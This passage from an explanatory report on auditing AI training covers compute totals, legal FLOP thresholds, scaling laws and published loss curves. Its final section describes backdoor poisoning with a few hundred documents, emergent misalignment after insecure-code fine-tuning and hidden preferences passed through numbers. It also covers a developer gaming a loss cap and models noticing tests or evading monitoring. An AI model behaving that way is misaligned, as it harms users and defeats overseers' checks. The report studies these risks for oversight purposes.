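| 0.53 million (a fifth) | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 173% | 87% |
| 0.27 million (a tenth) | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 346% | 173% |

This check can catch a large understatement of chip-hours, but not one by a factor of two. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the chip-hours it did, the figure would have been physically impossible. A fifth would have been hard to believe, but half would have looked plausible.

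The 2025 paper also reports the training speed, which allows a finer check. One update took 19.926 seconds and used 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. That makes 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the paper's figure. At this rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours, within about 0.1% of the reported total. DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 gives exactly the reported 2,664,000. The total may therefore have been calculated from a rate and a token count instead of read from a meter, which would be an innocent explanation for the close agreement.

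The batch schedule bounds the number of updates. DeepSeek started with 3,072 sequences per batch and gradually increased this to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens. Depending on how quickly the batch grew, pretraining took between about 235,000 and 265,000 updates.

The 2025 paper gives the speed per chip as 385 trillion FLOP per second, while the simple formula implies 343 trillion. Since the token rates match, the difference must come from how DeepSeek counted operations. The paper's figure includes attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, and the simple formula leaves it out. A third convention in the same paper gives 432 trillion. The run's total could therefore be correctly reported as 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the convention.

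All this makes the final training run plausible, but it doesn't establish what the model cost to develop. DeepSeek's widely quoted total of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and, the company says, excludes earlier research and trial runs. The report describes four trial runs on a model with 229 billion parameters. By the same formula, these alone would have used about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of the main run. Auditors can't tell from the totals how many other runs there were.

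The figures also don't show how much a model's training relied on other models. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, 0.2% of the total. In that stage it transferred reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, but the total excludes the compute used to train that model. An auditor also couldn't tell from a count of 14.8 trillion tokens whether other AI models had generated some of them.

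### Crossing a legal threshold

A compute total is most useful for deciding whether a legal duty applies. In Europe, a model above 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and one above 10²⁵ is presumed to carry systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold. The news site PPC Land reports that the guidelines require compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

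DeepSeek-V3 is safely below 10²⁵ under every counting convention. The invented model is above 10²⁶, because even with a 30% error, its total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ would be at least 1.05 × 10²⁶. If the developer had counted only pretraining, the total would have been 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the same error could have put the model above or below 10²⁶.

When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, outsiders have to estimate. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. It estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be above the American threshold of 10²⁶ even if the estimate were three times too high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could be on either side of that threshold. Epoch's 90% error bands for models in its database range from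 a factor of 3 either way, when the main details are known, to a factor of 31, when the estimate is largely guesswork.

Epoch estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a regulator relying on it would have put the model in the wrong legal category. The method also overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models, such as DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, for which its estimate was nearly five times too high.

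### Looking for undeclared runs

An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can compare their capacity with the runs it has declared. This can be quite informative for a small developer. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, its cluster of 2,048 chips would need about 165 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so if the company had no other hardware, an auditor could rule out a secret run of that size within a single quarter.

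The method hardly works for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The invented run would have occupied 44,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2.5% of that capacity. The range spans 940,000 H100s, about twenty times as many as the run would have used. Even with an exact chip count, an auditor would find that final training runs leave most of the capacity unaccounted for, because it goes to serving users and running experiments.

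Chip ownership records are hard to compare with the compute a laboratory declares. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, whereas Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but give only part of them, at a first guess roughly half, to their frontier AI laboratories. An unexplained gap between owned and declared compute is therefore normal, and a run of any given size is getting easier to hide in one as companies spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

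### How much capability does compute buy?

Erben and colleagues find that compute is a decent guide to performance averaged over many tasks but unreliable for any one task. This is a problem for safety, where the question is often about a single skill, such as finding security holes in software.

A model trained with more compute can be less capable. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and only Llama was above the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks, including a set of competition mathematics problems (61.6 to 49.0).

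Better algorithms explain much of the difference, and they keep improving. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two years. At the high end, that drop would take less than seven months. An auditor who wants to convert compute into capability needs to know when the developer trained the model, and even then the range of estimates is very wide.

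Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch thinks this is why OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite probably using less training compute. Ranking the two models by total compute would therefore probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so this case doesn't show that compute stopped mattering.

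An auditor can use the RL lines on the invented page to estimate how much text the model wrote during that training. The 25,000 RL updates used 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²¹ each, which is ten times the compute of a pretraining update. The model has to write out its attempts before the software can learn from them, and writing takes about two operations per parameter per token in addition to the usual six for training. If the software trained on everything the model wrote, the model produced about 375 million tokens of attempts per update and more than 9 trillion over the whole stage. An auditor could conclude that the developer used RL on a large scale, but not which tasks it was used for.

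Models can also use more compute after training, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying a problem many times and picking the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can compensate with extra work on each question. Ansari reviewed the EU threshold, a revoked American one and a British code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to this later compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and later compute. That would be a better proxy in principle, but the later compute depends on the user's budget and isn't fixed when training ends.

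### Whose compute counts?

Even an honest developer has to decide which computation to count toward a model's total. Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that directly changed the final model's weights, along with computation that produced by-products useful only for training that model. They would leave out abandoned experiments. This is sensible because experiments mostly advance a company's general knowledge, but the official total can then be a small part of the computation the company used.

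It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training text with other models. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because a developer can reuse the text elsewhere and auditors can rarely tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the EU AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a company trains a very large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁴ (distillation). The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability, but its own training would use only a tenth of the compute set as the European threshold.

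Fine-tuning barely changes a model's total compute, since it usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a Llama model with further training. Preference tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They consider this gain marginal but warn that similar methods can greatly improve particular skills, including ones that matter for systemic risk. The same small amount of compute could also remove a model's safety training, and the total would be the same in either case.

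Companies can also combine models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component because it is practical, but they admit that a company could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. For models merged by averaging their weights, they would count a shared starting model once and add the compute used to train each branch separately. Two companies' totals are comparable only if both followed the same rules, so an auditor needs to see the accounting method as well as the total.

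### The argument over thresholds

Because of these blind spots, some researchers think compute thresholds do more harm than good. Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the AI Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and judged systems by their use. Recent models give the critics some support. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

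Supporters of compute thresholds also disagree on where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and the point at which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that companies can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test and the alternatives work less well. Outsiders can roughly check the estimate without seeing the weights or the data. Large runs are also expensive, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They would raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no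 systemic risk, and would review it twice a year. Ansari, who is much more critical of current law, also accepts thresholds as a first screen.

Compute thresholds seem defensible as a first screen. A false alarm means some paperwork and an evaluation, which is tolerable for a company that has just spent heavily on training. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and a higher threshold makes that more likely as algorithms improve. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But officials need some other reason to suspect the model, such as surprisingly good benchmark results, and a model used only inside a company may have no public results.

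Passing the screen also does not show what a developer trained the model to do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) observes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime. The two runs differ at most in code and data, so Shavit's scheme would have developers keep a record of each run for inspectors, not just a total.

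## What does a loss curve reveal?

Developers record the loss throughout a training run and plot it against the number of updates. The invented page gives only the end of this curve, a loss of 1.80, and a note that the loss had almost stopped falling. An auditor can compare that final loss with the loss expected for a run of that size, because loss falls quite predictably as models and datasets grow. The full curve also shows some of the problems that occurred during training.

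### The loss to expect

Researchers call the relationship between loss and the size of a run a scaling law. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models to work out how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Engineers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built using the results:

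L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to the results of many smaller runs.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some loss would remain because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which surname a novelist will pick for a minor character. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having finite data. These two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but more and more slowly. If *a* is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the model-size term.

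Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For the invented model's 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, these give:

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 1.80

The reported loss therefore matches the declared size, but this is weak evidence that the size is right. E makes up nearly all of the predicted loss, so even large misstatements of size barely change it. If the developer had secretly used ten times as much data, the formula would predict a loss of 1.77, and an auditor might easily attribute the difference to cleaner data.

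The constants also apply only to one kind of text, one training method and one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so an auditor would ideally fit new constants to the developer's own small runs. Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

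An auditor with such a forecast has reason to ask about an unexpected loss. A loss well above the forecast suggests a bug or bad data. A loss well below it could mean the developer found a better method, used more compute than it declared, or let some of the test text into the training data.

### An error that outsiders found in a plot

The Chinchilla law contained a mistake, which outsiders found using DeepMind's published plots. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the plots and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's published constants didn't fit the reconstructed points, disagreed with the results of two other methods in DeepMind's study, and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

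A developer with a fixed compute budget wants the N and D that give the lowest loss. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*). If this exponent is 0.5, a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more data. DeepMind reported an interval for the exponent that was only about 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 experiments, whereas DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

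*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with software that recovers data points from published figures. It found an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width. That agrees with the earlier calculation, because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of experiments, so DeepMind would have needed about 1,600 times as many runs to make it forty times narrower.

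Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. DeepMind's curve-fitting software stopped before reaching the best fit because of a poor choice of scale, and DeepMind rounded the constants too heavily in the paper. The original researchers acknowledged the point about the intervals. The study's main conclusion, that model size and data should grow together, still held, with an exponent of about 0.50.

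The corrected constants also show how far an auditor can trust a scaling law. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is within the range of DeepMind's experiments, the original and corrected formulas both predict a loss of 2.13. The invented model is far outside that range, and there they disagree:

| Run | Loss predicted by the 2022 constants | Loss predicted by the 2024 constants |
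|---|---|---|
| As declared | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| A tenth of the parameters | 1.85 | 1.94 |
| A tenth of the data | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Ten times the data | 1.77 | 1.87 |

Switching from one set of constants to the other changes the predicted loss for the declared run more than a tenfold error in the run's size would. An auditor who took either set from the literature therefore couldn't detect such an error.

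Besiroglu and colleagues could check DeepMind's five constants because the plots showed individual runs. If DeepMind had published only the constants, outsiders would have had no data points to fit.

### Reading the whole curve

In a healthy run, the loss drops steeply at first and then declines slowly for months. If the updates are too large, they can overshoot, and the loss climbs and never recovers, which engineers call divergence. A spike is a sudden rise that may go away by itself or turn into divergence.

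Loss spikes are common in large training runs. Google's engineers saw about twenty while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in 2022. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 updates before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches. When they tried the skipped batches on a different checkpoint, no spike occurred, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported no rollbacks for V3.

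An auditor can recognise a restart by a gap in the curve or a stretch that appears twice. However, a developer can remove these signs by deleting the abandoned stretches from the plot. Plotting loss against chip-hours instead of updates makes this harder, because the abandoned updates still used chip-hours.

The curve also bends when engineers change the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They usually lower it towards the end of a run, and the loss then falls faster for a while as the weights settle. If a curve ends without this final drop, the developer may have stopped early or may plan to train the model further. An unexplained drop in the middle has several possible causes. For example, the training loss can fall simply because the developer started using more code, which is more predictable than most prose.

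Auditors can also compare the training loss with the held-out loss, which engineers measure on text kept out of training. If the model sees each document only once and the two sets of text are similar, the two losses should be close. A training loss that keeps falling while the held-out loss stalls suggests that the model is memorising repeated documents. A surprisingly low held-out loss may mean that the test text was in the training data.

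These diagnostics work only for faults that affect a large part of training, so a run with a few poisoned documents can still have a smooth curve.

### What convergence shows

The invented page reports that the loss fell by less than 0.1% over the last 50,000 updates. This small drop mostly reflects the length of the run and doesn't show that the model had learned nearly everything it could. Those updates covered only the last 5% of the data. Under the 2022 constants, the loss should have fallen by about 0.05% in that time, so almost any run of this size would show a drop of less than 0.1%. Doubling the data would still have lowered the loss by about 0.01. A curve can also flatten because engineers have reduced the learning rate to almost nothing and the weights have nearly stopped changing.

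Even true convergence shows only that the measured objective has stopped improving. In pretraining, that objective is to predict the tokens in the dataset, including any the developer wouldn't want there. Suppose an attacker adds programs in which a particular comment is always followed by insecure code. A model that learns to write insecure code after that comment predicts the dataset slightly better than one that doesn't. Successful training therefore favours the backdoor, so a converged loss isn't evidence that the model lacks it.

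Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since a reward that has levelled off may come from doing the task or from exploiting the scoring.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Large developers had long kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for common standards outweighed this.

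Pachocki reported log-perplexity, another name for the loss. OpenAI measured it on base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training.

The test text was OpenAI's own private code, which makes a good held-out set because the company knows it isn't on the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the making of that model, quotes OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

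GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. A loss in that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss.

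He doesn't know what these abilities will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the resulting proposal at length. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

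### Several explanations for one bend

Outsiders quickly found from the figures that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster, which OpenAI's product announcements hadn't made obvious. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

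Whether the trend will continue depends on what caused the change. If AI systems had started to speed up OpenAI's research, the trend might continue or steepen. A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. In that case, much of the fall was catching up, and the rate should slow again. The user doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on.

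The bend could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. Ord also objected that developers now train more heavily on code, which would improve a score measured on code even if the models had gained little elsewhere.

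All of these accounts fit the same 13 points. Plotting the losses against training compute instead of dates, as Raschka (2026) requests in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would help to distinguish the accounts. A jump in compute would support the catching-up account, while much lower losses at the same compute would indicate better methods or data.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect improvements from RL, developers can manipulate it, and a cap on it may lead them to use more RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

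Kaplan supported the first objection by comparing losses with Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score using a method developed by Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assumes that each model has one number for its capability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores about as well as random guessing, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. In between, the score rises along an S-shaped curve. Fitting these curves to many results together lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

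The figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out, include these:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used RL to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through problems at length before answering. Their losses are practically identical to GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models, so an auditor who ranked the models by loss would have wrongly put it ahead of o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

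The index reduces capability to one number, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, so outsiders can't easily reproduce it. But these weaknesses would hardly explain a 22-point difference between models whose losses differ by 0.002. Mowshowitz, who supports publishing perplexity, similarly infers from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but the two models' losses differed little.

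Anthropic's curve also revealed models that a list of products would have left out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the curve includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the capability index, so outsiders learned from the curve that the company already had a considerably stronger system internally.

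### Why the two curves are hard to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code. If one company's loss is 0.80 and the other's is 0.70, the second may have the better model or just more predictable code. Private code can include long stretches of boilerplate, which almost any model completes correctly, or unusual tools that no outside model has encountered. Because of these differences, each codebase has its own E, the irreducible loss in the scaling law.

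Kaplan therefore compares the slopes of the curves rather than their levels. This helps if the losses on the two codebases differ by a constant amount, but they may not. Suppose half of one company's code is boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly. The boilerplate halves both the company's average loss and the yearly fall in that loss. Two companies could then make equal progress and report slopes that differ by a factor of two.

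Tokenizers also distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model's tokenizer splits the line into 12 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 16, its loss per token is 0.75. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. An easy solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. OpenAI staff replied that they could make such an adjustment and hadn't yet proposed a specific rule.

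A shared test set would remove the difference in text as well. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov shows that this is feasible for models whose weights are public. He tested the base versions of 19 reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their tokenizers. His main result was similar for all three kinds of text, which slightly weakens Ord's worry about code.

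Each developer's training data would still matter. A model whose training data resemble the test will have an advantage that may not extend to other tasks. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ranked models trained on different datasets by benchmark scores rather than by their loss on a fixed dataset. They estimated that better data had improved the efficiency of small training runs twelvefold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better models and methods. If data matter that much at the frontier too, a common test could favour whichever company had collected the text most similar to it. Using several varied test sets, and replacing them regularly so that nobody could train on them, would reduce the problem.

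### Should developers agree on a maximum?

The best argument for Pachocki's proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which ability will be dangerous. A test for hacking skill can't detect an unexpected talent for biology, but a sharp improvement in general prediction is a sign that new abilities may appear. Loss also doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do when models score near 100%. And developers can forecast loss before a training run, so they could respect a limit without first building a model that exceeds it.

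Loss also has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A loss threshold might catch those models, which a compute threshold at that level would miss.

Kaplan's strongest argument is that developers would respond to a cap, since they could keep improving their models through RL. Lorica notes that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among his 19 models, scores on Epoch AI's public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% range: 35% to 75%).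 If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown would be smaller if developers moved researchers and chips from pretraining to RL.

A developer normally wants its loss to look low, but under a cap it would want the loss to look high, and it could raise the figure fairly easily. Suppose it trains a model to reserve 4% of its probability for a token that never occurs in real text. Every real token then gets 4% less probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would report 0.72, outside the window that worries Pachocki. In use, the developer would block the extra token and recover the original model. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities would spot this at once, but one who saw only the loss would not. Davidmanheim agrees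 that deliberate sabotage is trivial, though he thinks pretraining loss is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives.

It is also unclear how closely loss follows capability, even without manipulation. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but two indexes of model capability showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts one token at a time, and a model that predicts better may not make equally good use of a long chain of reasoning.

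Loss seems more useful for prompting scrutiny than for setting a cap. A sudden fall like OpenAI's gives outsiders a good reason to examine a model closely, even before they know what to look for. But a stable loss is weak evidence that a model hasn't become more capable, since o3 could gain 22 points without a visible change in loss. A company that stayed under a cap might therefore still have built a much more capable model. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring. A base model's loss can help forecast overall capability, but it gives almost no information about how well the model can evade monitoring.

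## Which dangerous properties can training averages hide?

Researchers have trained models with known problems, either by planting the problem or by creating conditions in which it was likely to appear. Because the problems are known, we can ask whether the loss, the reward or a note about convergence would have revealed them. Most of these experiments focus on how the models behaved, so we often have to estimate what an auditor would have seen in the training figures.

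### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's pretraining data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. This would make the largest models the hardest to attack, because they train on the most data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

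The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The test measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at all sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

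The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. Random gibberish is hard to predict, but even if the loss on each of these tokens were 10 higher than on ordinary text, the mean loss over the whole run would have risen by only 0.000016. In one of the invented model's batches of 50 million tokens, a single poisoned document would add about 0.0003 to the loss for that update, no more than the usual random fluctuation. These are estimates from the paper's token counts rather than measured losses, but they suggest that an auditor would be unlikely to spot the backdoor on a loss curve. Held-out loss would not help either, unless the held-out text happened to contain the trigger.

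The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to create this backdoor. The backdoored models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly altered, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison. A developer could therefore truthfully publish a normal refusal rate and benchmark scores for a model that would help anyone who knew the trigger with harmful requests.

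An auditor can't tell from the number of later updates on clean data whether a backdoor is gone, even if they know it was there. Souly and colleagues used three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked almost perfectly each time. Further clean training weakened all three backdoors, but at different rates, and one that faded quickly at first later proved more persistent than another.

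The experiments covered only simple behaviours. A subtler backdoor, such as one that makes an agent misbehave in a particular situation, might take more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and their models all had far fewer than 400 billion parameters. If 250 documents were enough for the invented model too, they would contain less than one in 100 million of its training tokens.

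### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also damage a model by accident, without an attacker poisoning its data. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a selected set. These included recommendations of dangerous activities and claims that AI should rule over people. This spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others is known as emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mentions that even "I am bored" could prompt a misaligned reply.

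Betley and colleagues also ran a control with the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared. The two fine-tuning runs had the same number of examples and the same code in the answers, so their update counts would match and their losses would probably be similar. An auditor couldn't have told from these figures which model was dangerous.

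Zhang and colleagues studied the loss directly, training models with up to 32 billion parameters on data such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The team also varied the learning rate in several ways, looking for a run that reached the same loss or lower with clearly better behaviour, and didn't find one. Within a single dataset, then, the loss was quite a good guide to misalignment, but the models that had learned their training data best were the most misaligned, which is the opposite of what an auditor would expect. An auditor who knew that the data consisted of bad advice could have used the loss to judge how much of it the model had absorbed, but would otherwise have mistaken the falling loss for success.

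Training data can cause misalignment without looking malicious. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each chemistry question from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A developer could accurately describe either dataset as "chemistry answers written by people". Averaging over test questions can also hide how uneven the damage is, since a model might score 73 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another.

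### A preference hidden in numbers

Anyone who read the training data in those experiments could at least have noticed insecure code or reckless financial advice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading the data wouldn't help. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and then had it continue sequences of numbers, which never mentioned the animal. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, it often picked up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one test by Cloud and colleagues, the share of answers that named the owl as the model's favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%.

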